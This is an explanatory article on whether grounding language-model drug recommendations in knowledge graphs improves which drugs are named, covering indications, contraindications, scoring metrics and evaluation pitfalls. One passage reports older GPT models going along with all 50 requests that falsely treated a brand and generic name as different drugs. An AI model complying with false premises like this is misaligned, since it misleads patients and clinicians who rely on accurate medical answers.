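# Grounding medical answers from language models in knowledge graphs, and whether it helps them find the right drugs

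## Asking a language model which drugs to use

Doctors and patients increasingly ask language models about medicines. These models are programs that are trained on large amounts of text and answer by predicting which words come next. Typically, users want to know which drugs treat a condition and which ones the patient must avoid. A model can answer only from what it learned in training, or a developer can fetch facts from an outside source, such as a drug database, and have the model answer from those. Researchers call this second approach grounding. In medicine, the source is often a knowledge graph, a database in which labeled links such as "treats" or "must not be used in" connect entities such as drugs and diseases.

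A language model asked which drugs to use can name an unsuitable drug or leave out a suitable one. Ciprofloxacin, a common antibiotic, would be an unsuitable choice for a woman with a urinary tract infection who also has myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. It treats such infections, but it can weaken her muscles further, and Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026), in *LABEL*, use it as their example of a drug that must not be given to people with her disease. An answer on type 2 diabetes that never mentioned metformin would leave out a suitable drug. Omissions are harder to catch, because a pharmacist who reads the first answer can strike out ciprofloxacin, but nothing in the second brings metformin to mind. The two errors also make each other worse, since a patient who cannot have the drug at the top of the list needs an alternative, which the model may have left out.

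### How a model arrives at an answer

In its main phase of training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in a vast body of text. Each prediction leads to small adjustments in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Facts that help with prediction end up in the weights as the model's stored knowledge, but there is no entry for metformin that anyone could look up. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, adjusting the weights further on a smaller set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers. The model writes its reply to a question piece by piece, basing each piece on the question and the reply so far. *Generative Language Models for Disease Treatment Recommendations* (Medeiros Neto, Barros and colleagues, 2026), a review of 42 studies, lists three things a model can draw on when it answers: the main phase of training,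 fine-tuning, and external documents.

A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model. One study in the review asked only "How to treat disease?", replacing "disease" with the name of one of 60 conditions. Twenty-seven of the studies added a patient's symptoms or some background on the disease. Prompt engineering means changing the wording, examples or steps of the instruction without giving the model new medical facts. A developer might add a worked example, or tell the model to go through the guidelines before ranking the treatments. Such a prompt can include a patient's symptoms, which are facts about the patient, but not a list of the drugs that treat those symptoms, because that would give the model the knowledge being tested.

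In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a separate program searches a source for text or records relevant to the question and adds what it finds to the prompt before the model answers. The model's weights do not change. For the woman with the infection, the program might look up both of her conditions and fetch a line saying that ciprofloxacin must not be used in myasthenia gravis. With that line in its input, the model no longer needs to have stored the fact. RAG is the usual way to ground answers, but it does not guarantee grounding, because a model can receive the right line and still answer from stored knowledge.

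### One set of facts in three forms

What the program fetches depends on how the source holds its facts. Here is a very small knowledge graph:

```
metformin       --treats-->               type 2 diabetes
metformin       --must not be used in-->  severe kidney impairment
metformin       --used off-label for-->   polycystic ovary syndrome
ciprofloxacin   --treats-->               urinary tract infection
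ciprofloxacin   --must not be used in-->  myasthenia gravis
type 2 diabetes --is a kind of-->         diabetes mellitus
```

Each line is an edge, which states one fact as two entities and the relation between them. Metformin has links to both type 2 diabetes and severe kidney impairment, and without the words on the arrows a program could not tell which condition the drug treats and which one rules it out. A program can also follow several edges in a row. If a doctor asks about diabetes mellitus, which has no direct link to any drug in the graph, the program can go from there to type 2 diabetes and then to metformin. It should then report metformin for type 2 only. Real graphs are much larger. PrimeKG, which Rayeed and colleagues use, has 9,388 edges for approved uses and 30,675 for conditions that rule a drug out.

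A relational database holds the same facts as rows in tables with fixed columns:

| Drug | Relation | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| metformin | treats | type 2 diabetes |
| metformin | must not be used in | severe kidney impairment |
| metformin | used off-label for | polycystic ovary syndrome |
| ciprofloxacin | treats | urinary tract infection |
| ciprofloxacin | must not be used in | myasthenia gravis |

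The sixth edge joins two conditions, so it does not fit in this table. It needs a second table, with one column for the condition and another for the broader condition it belongs to. To answer the question about diabetes mellitus, the database matches "type 2 diabetes" in one table with "type 2 diabetes" in the other. The tables hold the same content as the graph, and developers can convert one form into the other. In practice, each further step in a chain of facts requires another match between tables, whereas a graph query just follows another edge.

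Free text, by contrast, can express the same warning in different ways. RemedyRepack's version of the official US label for ciprofloxacin, *CIPROFLOXACIN tablets, for oral use* (2026), contains the sentence "Avoid ciprofloxacin in patients with known history of myasthenia gravis." A patient guide on the website of DrugCentral, a drug database, uses the words "should not be used" for the same patients. A graph needs only one edge to represent this warning, but a program that searches text has to recognise both sentences and any other wording that writers use.

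Text also carries detail that an edge drops. According to the label text in Guideline Central's *METFORMIN HYDROCHLORIDE (GLUCOPHAGE XR,GLUCOPHAGE) Drug Information*, Glucophage, a brand of metformin, is for use alongside diet and exercise in adults and in children from the age of ten. The edge includes none of this. Doctors measure kidney function by the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), roughly how fast the kidneys clean the blood. According to the label in PrescriberPoint's *Metformin Hydrochloride Prescribing Information*, metformin must not be used below an eGFR of 30, and starting it between 30 and 45 is not recommended. The edge for the kidney warning keeps the first rule without its number and omits the second. A graph's builders can attach such conditions to an edge, but they have to decide to do so.

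A program can collect every "treats" edge that ends at type 2 diabetes in a knowledge graph and know that it has all the drugs the graph holds for that disease. With free text, it can never be sure that it has found every relevant sentence. This is the main attraction of a structured source for questions that ask for all suitable drugs. Much of the structured data originally comes from text. The graph in *Traceable Drug Recommendation over Medical Knowledge Graphs* (2025), for instance, derives from a large collection of Chinese drug leaflets. US labels are well suited to this kind of conversion because federal rules, in the current eCFR, prescribe their headings and their order.

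### What makes a drug suitable

An indication is a condition that a drug is approved to treat. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) grants this approval. The Code of Federal Regulations (*21 CFR § 201.57*, 2017) allows the label of a non-biological drug to list an indication only if it is supported by substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled studies.

A contraindication is a situation in which a drug must not be given because the risk "clearly outweighs any possible therapeutic benefit". The FDA's labeling rule, which sets this standard, admits only known hazards, not theoretical ones. The situation can arise from a disease, the patient's age or sex, or another drug. Under the FDA's *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011), a guide for companies that write labels, a side effect that doctors have already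 observed ordinarily justifies a contraindication only if the risk outweighs the benefit for every patient in that situation and the evidence that the drug causes the harm is well established. An ordinary warning needs only reasonable evidence of a causal link. A boxed warning falls between the two in practice, though it is often the most prominent item on the label. The FDA uses it, among other things, for serious harm that doctors can prevent by avoiding the drug in a particular situation.

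Ciprofloxacin shows why this matters when grading a model's answers. The contraindications section of the RemedyRepack label lists only allergy to ciprofloxacin or related drugs and use together with the drug tizanidine. Myasthenia gravis appears in the boxed warning and under warnings and precautions, with the instruction to avoid ciprofloxacin in patients who have it. Rayeed and colleagues call it a contraindication, and for the patient the difference is slight. But a grader who strictly followed the label's headings would mark "contraindicated in myasthenia gravis" as wrong, while one who followed the edge in the small graph above would mark it as right.

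Off-label use means using an approved drug in a way that its approval does not cover. According to the FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*, this can mean treating a different disease, giving a different dose or giving the drug in a different way. An edge between a drug and a disease can record only use for a different disease. For example, *Metformin*, a clinical reference entry by Patel, Hosein and Pinto, lists type 2 diabetes as the drug's one approved use, and polycystic ovary syndrome, diabetes in pregnancy and the prevention of type 2 diabetes as unapproved uses. Off-label prescribing is legal and often sensible, for example when no approved drug exists or the patient has tried them all, although the FDA has not found the drug safe and effective for that purpose. More than half of all use of cancer drugs is off-label, according to the Congressional Research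 Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs*.

The drugs approved for a condition are not always the same as the drugs appropriate for it. Suggesting metformin for polycystic ovary syndrome counts as a mistake if the correct answers include only approved drugs, but as a good answer if they are based on what specialists prescribe.

### Listing and choosing

Language models do well in medical licensing examinations, but this doesn't show that they can be trusted when a clinician asks which drugs to use, because the tasks differ. An examination question typically offers a few options, one of them correct. Someone who guesses among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and someone who can rule out two of them will be right half the time, still without knowing the answer.

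Rayeed and colleagues use a test of this kind. Each question lists the disease a drug treats alongside four diseases drawn at random. The researchers attach each of the five to an opening such as "X is a drug used to treat the disease called" and calculate the probability the model assigns to each completion, averaged over its tokens. The most probable one counts as the model's answer. Random guessing would score 20 per cent. The options help the model because the true disease only has to be more probable than the other four, even if the model would have written something else unprompted, and general medical knowledge may be enough to rule some of those four out. The researchers therefore also built a harder version, with closely related diseases as the wrong options and a further option for "not enough information".

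A request for a list gives the model no such help. The model has to produce each drug name itself, choosing from every word it could write, and decide when to stop without being told how many drugs are suitable. It can leave out suitable drugs by stopping too early or include unsuitable ones by continuing too long, so a list needs two scores. Recall is the share of the suitable drugs that the list names, and precision is the share of the listed drugs that are suitable.

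The five-option test also gives the drug and asks for the disease, whereas a clinician starts from the disease. A graph can be read in either direction along the same edge, but a language model has to complete a different sentence for each direction, and it may succeed at one and fail at the other. Finally, many examination questions ask for the best treatment. A model could answer all of these correctly by storing the first-choice drug for every condition, and still be of little use to a patient who cannot take that drug.

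### Two claims to test

The case for knowledge graphs rests on two claims. The first is that prompt engineering cannot fill gaps in a model's domain knowledge. This is true almost by definition for a fact the model never stored, since rewording the prompt adds no new facts and a correct answer would be a lucky guess. Rayeed and colleagues argue similarly that a better prompt will not supply a contraindication that was missing from the model's training text. Medeiros Neto and colleagues also conclude that prompting strategies still depend on what the model has stored.

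But a model may leave a drug out of its answer even when its weights contain information about that drug. For example, it may list four drugs and omit a fifth that it would have confirmed if asked. An instruction to be exhaustive might then be enough to make it include the fifth. How far the first claim holds in practice therefore depends on how many of the omitted drugs are also missing from the weights, which can't be determined from the answer alone.

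The second claim is that grounding in a knowledge graph can fill the gaps. For this to work, the graph must contain the relevant edge, the program must find it under whatever name the clinician used, and the model must then use it. Rayeed and colleagues point out that better searching won't find a contraindication that the prose being searched omits, and they want safety questions to go to structured databases and official labels instead.

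Grounding might make an answer worse. If eight drugs suit a condition and the graph contains only five of them, a model restricted to the graph will omit three that it might otherwise have named. If the model could already name all eight, the graph could not add any suitable drugs. A fair test has to ask the same model the same questions with and without the graph, and count the drugs lost as well as those gained.

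## Measuring whether the right drugs were found

To count the drugs that an answer gains or loses when the model uses a graph, researchers need a reference list of the right drugs. Specialists can write this list, or researchers can take it from a treatment guideline or a database. Whoever makes the list should finish it before seeing any answers, because a plausible drug is hard to reject once a model has named it. Researchers then convert all drug names to one standard form, check which names appear in both the answer and the reference list, and calculate scores from the counts.

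### Deciding what counts as a match

If an answer has "Glucophage", a brand name for metformin, where the reference list has "metformin", a program that compares spellings will wrongly count one missed drug and one incorrect drug. Researchers therefore replace brand names with generic ones and remove salt names such as "hydrochloride". They also need a rule for tablets that combine two drugs.

Answers that name a class of drugs are harder to score. In *Large language model processing capabilities of ChatGPT 4.0* (Schmutz, Sommer and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT's suggestions for a case of rectal cancer included "EGFR inhibitors", a class of cancer drugs, with two members of the class as examples. If naming a class counts as naming every drug in it, two words can raise recall a great deal, but if it counts for nothing, a sensible answer may score zero. *Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion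 for Molecular Tumor Boards* (Berman, Sundberg Malek and colleagues, 2025) accepted either "PARP inhibitor" or "olaparib", a drug in that class. A stricter rule would also be reasonable, but scores from the two rules would not be comparable.

The choice of reference list can matter even more. Berman and colleagues tested Llama 2, an early open model, on cases from a molecular tumor board, a group of specialists who use a tumor's mutations to help choose cancer treatments. When a clinician wrote the questions, 25 per cent of the answers gave the treatment the board chose, and another 37.5 per cent gave one that the reviewing clinician considered a plausible alternative. The model's score is therefore 25 per cent or 62.5 per cent, depending on whether the list includes alternatives.

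Matching long answers by hand is slow, so researchers often use a second language model to do it. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) checked such a grader against 1,410 judgments by three doctors in *First, do NOHARM*, a test built on doctors' requests for specialist advice. The grader agreed with the doctors at 0.80, and the doctors agreed with each other at 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The right drug at the wrong dose earned half credit.

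### Scoring a list

With the names matched, "right drugs named" means the drugs that appear both in the answer and on the reference list. The usual scores are:

```
recall    = right drugs named / drugs on the reference list
precision = right drugs named / all drugs named
F1        = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
Jaccard   = right drugs named / drugs on at least one of the two lists
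recall@k  = right drugs among the first k named / drugs on the reference list
```

F1 combines recall and precision but stays close to the lower of the two, so excellent recall can't make up for very poor precision. Jaccard measures the overlap between the lists.

Suppose the reference list has 10 drugs. Answer A names 6 drugs, of which 5 are right, and answer B names 30, of which 9 are right.

| | Named | Right | Recall | Precision | F1 | Jaccard |
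|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 6 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Answer B | 30 | 9 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.29 |

A and the reference list together contain 11 different drugs (6 + 10 − 5), and 5 of them are in both, so the Jaccard score is 5/11, or 0.45. On a single question, F1 and Jaccard always rank two answers in the same order, because F1 equals 2J/(1 + J), where J is the Jaccard score.

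Recall within the top k (recall@k) matters when the model ranks its suggestions and the reader reads only the first few. If B has only 4 right drugs among its first 6, its recall@6 is 0.40, lower than A's 0.50. With 10 drugs on the reference list, recall@5 cannot exceed 0.50, because five suggestions can cover at most half the list.

Some papers instead report Hit@k, the share of questions with at least one right entry among the first k, which is much easier to score well on. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) used both scores in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* to assess lists of possible diagnoses for skin patients. With an improved search, the share of cases in which Llama-3.1-70B ranked a correct diagnosis first rose by 5.3 percentage points, but the share of all correct diagnoses that appeared in its top five rose by only 1.0 point.

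Averaging recall over many questions also needs care, because the result depends on the method. If a model finds both of the 2 suitable drugs for one condition and 10 of the 40 for another, the average of the two recalls is 0.63, while pooling the drugs gives 12 out of 42, or 0.29. Both figures are correct, but pooling gives more weight to conditions with many drugs.

F1 puts A ahead of B because it gives recall and precision equal weight. A common variant, F2, treats recall as twice as important:

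```
F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)
```

A now scores 0.54 and B 0.64, so the order reverses. The better answer depends on how it will be used. A doctor with a few minutes to choose a prescription is better off with A, because it has one wrong entry to catch and B has 21. B is more useful to a hospital pharmacist who will check every entry anyway, especially for a patient who has already tried the common drugs or cannot take them. B is also better if the 10 drugs are ones the patient must avoid. It leaves out one dangerous drug and A leaves out five, while wrongly listing a safe drug may only deprive the patient of an option.

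F1 and F2 treat all missing drugs alike. Wu and colleagues had specialists rate how much harm could come from taking each unsuitable action or omitting each suitable one, and weighted mild, moderate and severe harm at 1, 8 and 24. The specialists could also mark options as equivalent. Marking equivalents makes sense for drugs too, since a patient who needs one antibiotic loses little if the answer leaves out an equivalent one.

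### Long lists

Suppose a developer merges a model's own list, M, with the drugs that a graph returns, G. Every right drug in M is still in the merged list, and the reference list, R, has not changed. The top of the recall fraction can only grow or stay the same, and the bottom is fixed:

```
(M ∪ G) ∩ R contains M ∩ R,  so  recall(M ∪ G) ≥ recall(M)
```

Adding the graph's drugs to the model's list cannot lower recall, even if the graph returned drugs at random. A gain in recall from merging therefore means little unless the list's length and precision are also reported. Merging can also lower precision below that of either list. Suppose there are ten right drugs, and two answers each list the same five of them plus a different wrong one. The merged list has seven drugs, so recall stays at 0.50 while precision falls from 0.83 to 0.71. A fairer comparison cuts the merged list and the model's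 own list to the same length, or asks the model without the graph for as many drugs as the merged list contains.

Language models that list treatments freely can propose more than an expert physician does. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Decision Support in Personalized Oncology* (Benary, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an early test, compared treatment options listed by one expert physician and four models for each of 10 fictional cancer patients. The expert lists had a median of 4 options per patient, compared with 13 for BioMed LM, a model trained on medical papers, 11.5 for Perplexity, 7.5 for ChatGPT and 3 for Galactica. BioMed LM found a treatment for 54 of the patients' 59 mutations, compared with 21 in the expert lists.

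Against the experts' lists, BioMed LM had an F1 of 0.04, Perplexity 0.14, ChatGPT 0.17 and Galactica 0.19. Models with shorter lists scored higher, though four models are too few to make much of that. Benary and colleagues also tried two ways of combining the lists. Keeping only the options that at least two models agreed on gave an F1 of 0.29, higher than any single model's. Pooling the options that came with a literature or trial reference gave the highest recall, but it was still only 0.34. The experts' lists were also incomplete. Tumor board members judged two suggestions useful that only the models had made, and both had counted as errors in the scoring.

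Schmutz and colleagues saw the same tendency in 20 real cases from 2021. ChatGPT 4.0 suggested a median of three treatments per case, compared with the tumor board's one, and more often relied on weak evidence.

The models in these results are long out of date. Wu and colleagues, who have since updated their test with 2026 models, found instead that recall was worse than precision in nearly all of the models, and that omissions made up more than 80 per cent of the severe errors. Their cases call for tests, referrals and advice as well as drugs, and many of the omissions concerned advice and follow-up, so the figure doesn't show how complete current models' drug lists are. But it does make it unsafe to assume that models still name too many drugs. When Wu and colleagues reduced recall for answers longer than the experts' own, the order of the models barely changed, so long answers were not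 driving the ranking.

### Where a grounded answer loses drugs

A developer can't tell what to fix from a single recall figure, but recall for an answer that relies on a graph can be split into four steps. Coverage is the share of drugs on the reference list that the graph contains for the condition. Linking is the share of those drugs for which the program matches the names in the question to the right graph entries. Retrieval is the share of the linked drugs that the program fetches, and use is the share of the fetched drugs that the model names in its answer.

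```
recall = coverage × linking × retrieval × use
       = 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95
       = 0.73
```

Out of 100 suitable drugs, 95 are in the graph, about 86 remain after linking, 77 reach the model and 73 appear in the answer. No step loses more than about nine drugs, but together they lose 27. Improving linking could help more than improving the model, since perfect linking would raise recall from 0.73 to 0.81, while a model that used everything it received would raise it only to 0.77.

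The product is exact if each share is a fraction of the drugs left after the previous step. It becomes an estimate when researchers measure the steps on different questions, because a rare disease may be both hard to link and poorly covered. An average also doesn't show how the losses are spread across questions. If the program fails to recognise the name of a condition, it loses all the drugs for that condition. A linking score of 0.90 may therefore mean that one question in ten returns no drugs, not that every answer is missing a tenth of its drugs.

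The formula also assumes that the model adds nothing from memory. If the model could name half of the lost drugs from memory, recall would be 0.87 instead of 0.73, and the difference would not be due to the graph.

Kim and colleagues measured several of these steps for a system that searches medical text. They broke good answers to 200 questions into 1,924 essential facts and had medical experts look for each fact in the 16 best passages from the search. The passages contained 40.7 per cent of the facts. The passages that GPT-4o cited contained 30.6 per cent, and those that the smaller Llama-3.1-8B cited contained 22.1 per cent. Yet GPT-4o's answers covered 56.4 per cent of the facts that the search had missed, so much of what looked like a grounded answer came from the model's stored knowledge.

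The model can also lose many of the right treatments at the last step, when it writes the answer. Berman and colleagues examined 40 answers and found the tumor board's treatment in at least one cited article for 45 per cent of them, but only 25 per cent of the answers named it. The model therefore named at most 56 per cent of the tumor board treatments that appeared in its cited articles.

### Scores that mislead

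**A reference list from the graph under test.** If researchers take the right answers from the same graph that they give the model, coverage is 1.00 by construction. Any suitable drug that the graph lacks then counts as an error. Take the earlier case of a condition with eight suitable drugs, five of them in the graph:

| | Recall, graph's list | Precision, graph's list | Recall, full list | Precision, full list |
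|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names all eight | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Model with graph names five | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 1.00 |

On the graph's list, grounding seems to remove three errors. In fact it has removed three good drugs.

Testing against guidelines can be circular in the same way. Brown, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Precision Oncology in Non-small Cell Lung Cancer*, gave GPT-4 two lung cancer guidelines and marked its answers against a slightly later version of one of them. For one type of tumor, GPT-4 with the guidelines named the three preferred drugs. Without the guidelines, it named two of the three and added lorlatinib, which was not among the guideline's first-line options. Many hospitals want a model that follows guidelines, and this is a fair test of that, but it cannot reveal a suitable drug that the guideline leaves out.

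**Multiple-choice scores do not measure recall.** Models score much lower on medical exam questions when the answer options are removed. In *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026), mean accuracy across 14 models fell from 82.3 to 50.9 per cent, and the two models specialised in medicine lost the most. On diagnosis questions in *ROUNDS* (2026), the average for seven models fell from 76.9 to 57.0 per cent. Treatment questions may be harder than diagnosis questions. In *Assessing ChatGPT 4.0’s Capabilities in the United Kingdom Medical Licensing Examination (UKMLA)*, a test of an older model, only 51.2 per cent of answers to questions on managing a patient were correct without options, compared with 84.2 per cent for diagnosis. Some of these drops may come from questions that make little sense without the options. The lower scores don't measure recall either, because each question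 still has only one expected answer.

**Small samples.** Suppose a model answers 105 of 150 questions correctly, or 70 per cent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formula for the uncertainty:

```
standard error = √(0.70 × 0.30 / 150) = 0.037
95% interval   = 0.70 ± 1.96 × 0.037 = 0.63 to 0.77
```

If the same model scores 76 per cent with a graph, the gain of 6 points has a margin of error of about 10 points either way when researchers treat the runs as unrelated. Miller recommends comparing the runs question by question, which reduces the margin because questions that are hard without the graph are often hard with it. With a correlation of 0.5 between the runs, the margin falls to about 7 points, so the true gain could still be zero.

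The formula above is for answers marked right or wrong. Recall can take any value from 0 to 1 on each question, so researchers should calculate the standard error from the spread of those values rather than count each drug as a separate trial. Drugs for the same condition tend to be found or missed together, so counting them separately would make the margin of error too small. With 10 drugs per question, 150 questions would be treated as 1,500, and the margin would shrink from 7 points to 2. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping of questions by passage tripled the standard error.

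The formula is unreliable in very small tests. In simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), its 95 per cent intervals contained the true score only 92.5 per cent of the time with 100 questions. When every answer gets the same mark, the interval has zero width. Brown and colleagues used 12 questions, and GPT-4 with the guidelines never suggested a treatment outside them. For the rate of such suggestions, the formula gives an interval of 0 to 0 per cent, while the Wilson interval, one of the methods Bowyer and colleagues recommend instead, gives 0 to 24 per cent.

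If answers are scored against a list from last year, a drug approved last month counts as an error. This penalises a model with a current database and favours one whose training ended around the time the list was made. Lists go out of date quickly in fast-moving fields. For example, the lung cancer guideline that Brown and colleagues used had reached its sixth version of 2024 by the end of June. Schmutz and colleagues chose cases from just before ChatGPT's training data ended, so that the board and the model had roughly the same drugs to choose from. For a grounded system, researchers also need to record the date of the database.

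### What health studies measure

Few published studies report enough to fill in the four steps. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a review in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, covers 157 studies of health-related language model systems that retrieve outside information, published or posted between January 2024 and mid-May 2026. Only 47 evaluated retrieval separately from the final answer. Of those, 32 reported recall and 23 reported some form of precision. In 116 of the 157 studies, nobody checked whether the retrieved evidence supported the answer.

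The review found 27 studies of systems that use a graph when answering. All 27 scored the final output, but only 11 evaluated what the system drew from the graph, such as the paths it followed, and only 6 evaluated the graph's quality. For most of these systems, a reader can't tell whether a drug missing from the answer was also missing from the graph. The reviewers warn that researchers may credit retrieval with gains that come from a better prompt or a different answer format.

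The systems were also rarely tested in clinical settings. In 140 of the studies, researchers tested the system entirely offline, outside anything like a clinical workflow. Two were prospective clinical studies, and three followed a system in actual use. Formal safety checks appeared in 45 studies, but only 10 of these had a main check that concerned clinical decisions and their consequences, a category that includes screening for contraindicated drugs.

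## Finding out why a model misses a drug fact

A model can miss a drug fact for three reasons. It may never have stored the fact, it may have stored the fact but be unable to produce it in reply to the question, or it may have misread the question and answered a different one. A better prompt can help only with the last two, but recall scores don't distinguish between the three causes.

The model's explanations offer some clues. For *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025), eleven doctors helped to check 75 answers for misuse of the information in the question, faulty logic and gaps in medical knowledge, which were the main problem. But a reader can't tell from an explanation whether a fact is absent from the model's weights or just hard to recall. To find out, researchers have to ask the model about the same fact in several ways.

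### Five ways to ask about one fact

Suppose that people with narcolepsy, a sleep disorder, must not take a gout drug called torvelund. Both the drug and the warning are made up. A researcher who wants to know why a model misses this warning can ask five questions, each in a new conversation so that one question doesn't give away the answer to the next:

1. Ask directly: "Which conditions rule out torvelund?"
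2. Ask in reverse: "Which gout drugs must a patient with narcolepsy avoid?"
3. Repeat the direct question, but let the model write out its reasoning first.
4. Offer five conditions, including narcolepsy, and ask which one rules out torvelund.
5. Add the sentence "Patients with narcolepsy must not take torvelund" to the prompt and repeat the direct question.

The expected results differ by cause:

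| Question | Never stored | Stored but not accessed | Question misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Narcolepsy missing | Narcolepsy missing | Answer to another question, such as a list of side effects |
| Reverse | Torvelund missing | Torvelund sometimes named | May be right, as the wording is new |
| With reasoning | Still missing | Often right | Sometimes right |
| With options | Right about one time in five | Usually right | Right if the options make the question clear |
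| Fact supplied | Right | Right | Often still wrong |

A model can pick the right option by luck. Asking four times, with different wrong options each time, is a better test because a model guessing at random would get all four right only once in 625 attempts.

A model can also work out the right option without having stored the fact. Many drug names, though not Torvelund, have a standard ending that indicates the drug's class, such as "-cillin" for penicillins. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 653 real drugs by replacing parts of their names. When the small model Qwen2.5-7B had to pick a drug's definition from a list, it relied mainly on the ending for 206 of them. OLMo-3-7B, a model of similar size, relied more on endings for drugs that appear less often in its training text. Endings don't help with facts that distinguish a drug from others in its class. For example,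 OLMo attributed naphazoline's mechanisms to antazoline.

Reasoning can help a model recall a fact even when the fact needs no working out. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) found two explanations. Some of the benefit comes from extra computation alone. When the reasoning of Gemini-2.5-Flash was replaced with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length, accuracy on one set of factual questions was 26.2 per cent, compared with 20.6 per cent with no reasoning. The rest of the benefit comes mostly from related facts that the model writes down while reasoning. For instance, a note about torvelund's effect on sleep might help the model recall the drug's connection to narcolepsy. But when the model made up facts during its reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

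Researchers can also supply the beginning of the answer, such as "nar", and let the model continue. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the answer, meaning its first word or piece of a word. This corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on general-knowledge questions with answers longer than one token. A random first token made the answers worse. However, few diseases begin with "nar", so a model could complete the word without having stored anything about torvelund.

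A model can misread a request even when it has the relevant fact and can produce it. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) used drugs whose brand and generic names the models could match almost perfectly. They then made requests that treated the two names as different drugs, such as asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4, all older models, went along with all 50 requests. They didn't use their knowledge that the names were equivalent to challenge the requests.

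If the model is still wrong after the researcher supplies text that plainly states the fact, it is misreading the question or the evidence. If the text corrects the answer, the model probably either had not stored the fact or could not recall it, and the researcher has to use the earlier questions to tell which. In *ChronoMedKG* (2026), a study of a graph that records when disease features appear, three models answered 76 to 86 per cent of questions on the onset of rare diseases correctly from memory. With evidence from the graph, they got 47 to 65 per cent of the remaining questions right. The other failures may come from gaps in the evidence or from misreading.

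### How often text mentions a drug's dangers

A model is more likely to have stored a fact that appears often in its training text. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that frequent facts were more likely to be recalled correctly, and that this link appeared early in training. *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) found a similar link between frequency and accuracy for clinical jargon, and larger models did better on the rarer terms.

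Rayeed and colleagues asked whether text mentions a drug's dangers as often as its uses. They randomly picked three indications and three contraindications for each of 574 drugs from PrimeKG, giving 1,722 facts of each kind. They then searched each drug's Wikipedia article and up to 40 abstracts from PubMed, a database of medical papers, for the disease's name or a recognised alternative. Half of the PubMed search looked specifically for harms.

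| Source | Indications mentioned | Contraindications mentioned | Within-drug odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.3% | 9.8% | 2.43 |
| PubMed abstracts | 26.3% | 11.4% | 2.77 |
| Both together | 29.0% | 15.9% | 2.19 |

The odds ratio compares each drug with itself. Without this step, a famous drug with a long article could distort the result, because its indications might be compared with the contraindications of an obscure drug. For each drug, the researchers count the indications that the text mentions (I₊) and omits (I₋), and do the same for contraindications (C₊ and C₋). N is the number of facts checked per drug, here six. The ratio is:

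```
odds ratio = sum of (I₊ × C₋ / N) / sum of (I₋ × C₊ / N)
```

Here is the calculation for four imaginary drugs:

| Drug | Indications mentioned | Contraindications mentioned | I₊ × C₋ / 6 | I₋ × C₊ / 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| B | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | | 1.33 | 0.83 |

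The odds ratio is 1.33/0.83, or 1.6. Drug D adds nothing to either sum because it is so obscure that the text mentions none of its facts, and the same would be true of a drug so famous that the text mentions all six. A ratio of 1 would mean that the text is equally likely to mention either kind of fact. The real figure is 2.19, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.85 to 2.59. Because this is a ratio of odds, it is larger than the ratio of the plain shares, 29.0 and 15.9 per cent, which is about 1.8.

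Drugs in PrimeKG have about three times as many contraindications as indications, and a short article can't list them all. Rayeed and colleagues still found the gap after adjusting for this, but mostly among drugs with few recorded facts. For drugs with 13 or more facts of the relevant kind, it shrank to about 2 points and could have been due to chance.

FDA labels show no such gap. Across the 472 drugs with a label, the labels mention 23.7 per cent of indications and 22.9 per cent of contraindications, an odds ratio of 1.05. Obscurity alone therefore doesn't explain the missing contraindications. Both shares are low partly because PrimeKG often records a narrower disease than the label. For example, it lists adult-onset myasthenia gravis for ciprofloxacin, where the label lists only myasthenia gravis.

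Only 2.6 per cent of PrimeKG's contraindications appear in the "Contraindications" section of the drug's label. Most of the others that the label mentions are in its warnings and lists of side effects. Four people read a sample of matching sentences from Wikipedia and the labels. More than 80 per cent of the sentences on contraindications were warnings, for instance that a drug may cause the condition, and only about 10 per cent ruled the drug out for patients who have it. Many of PrimeKG's "contraindications" are therefore not contraindications in the FDA's sense, which also affects how to interpret the models' scores.

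### What small models have stored

Rayeed and colleagues gave the five-option test described earlier to Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models, which anyone can download. They tested models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion weights on 600 facts of each kind. Random guessing would score 20 per cent.

| Kind of fact | Smallest model | Largest model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indications | 31.5% | 49.8% | 18.3 points |
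| Off-label uses | 28.5% | 35.8% | 7.3 points |
| Contraindications | 22.2% | 27.2% | 5.0 points |

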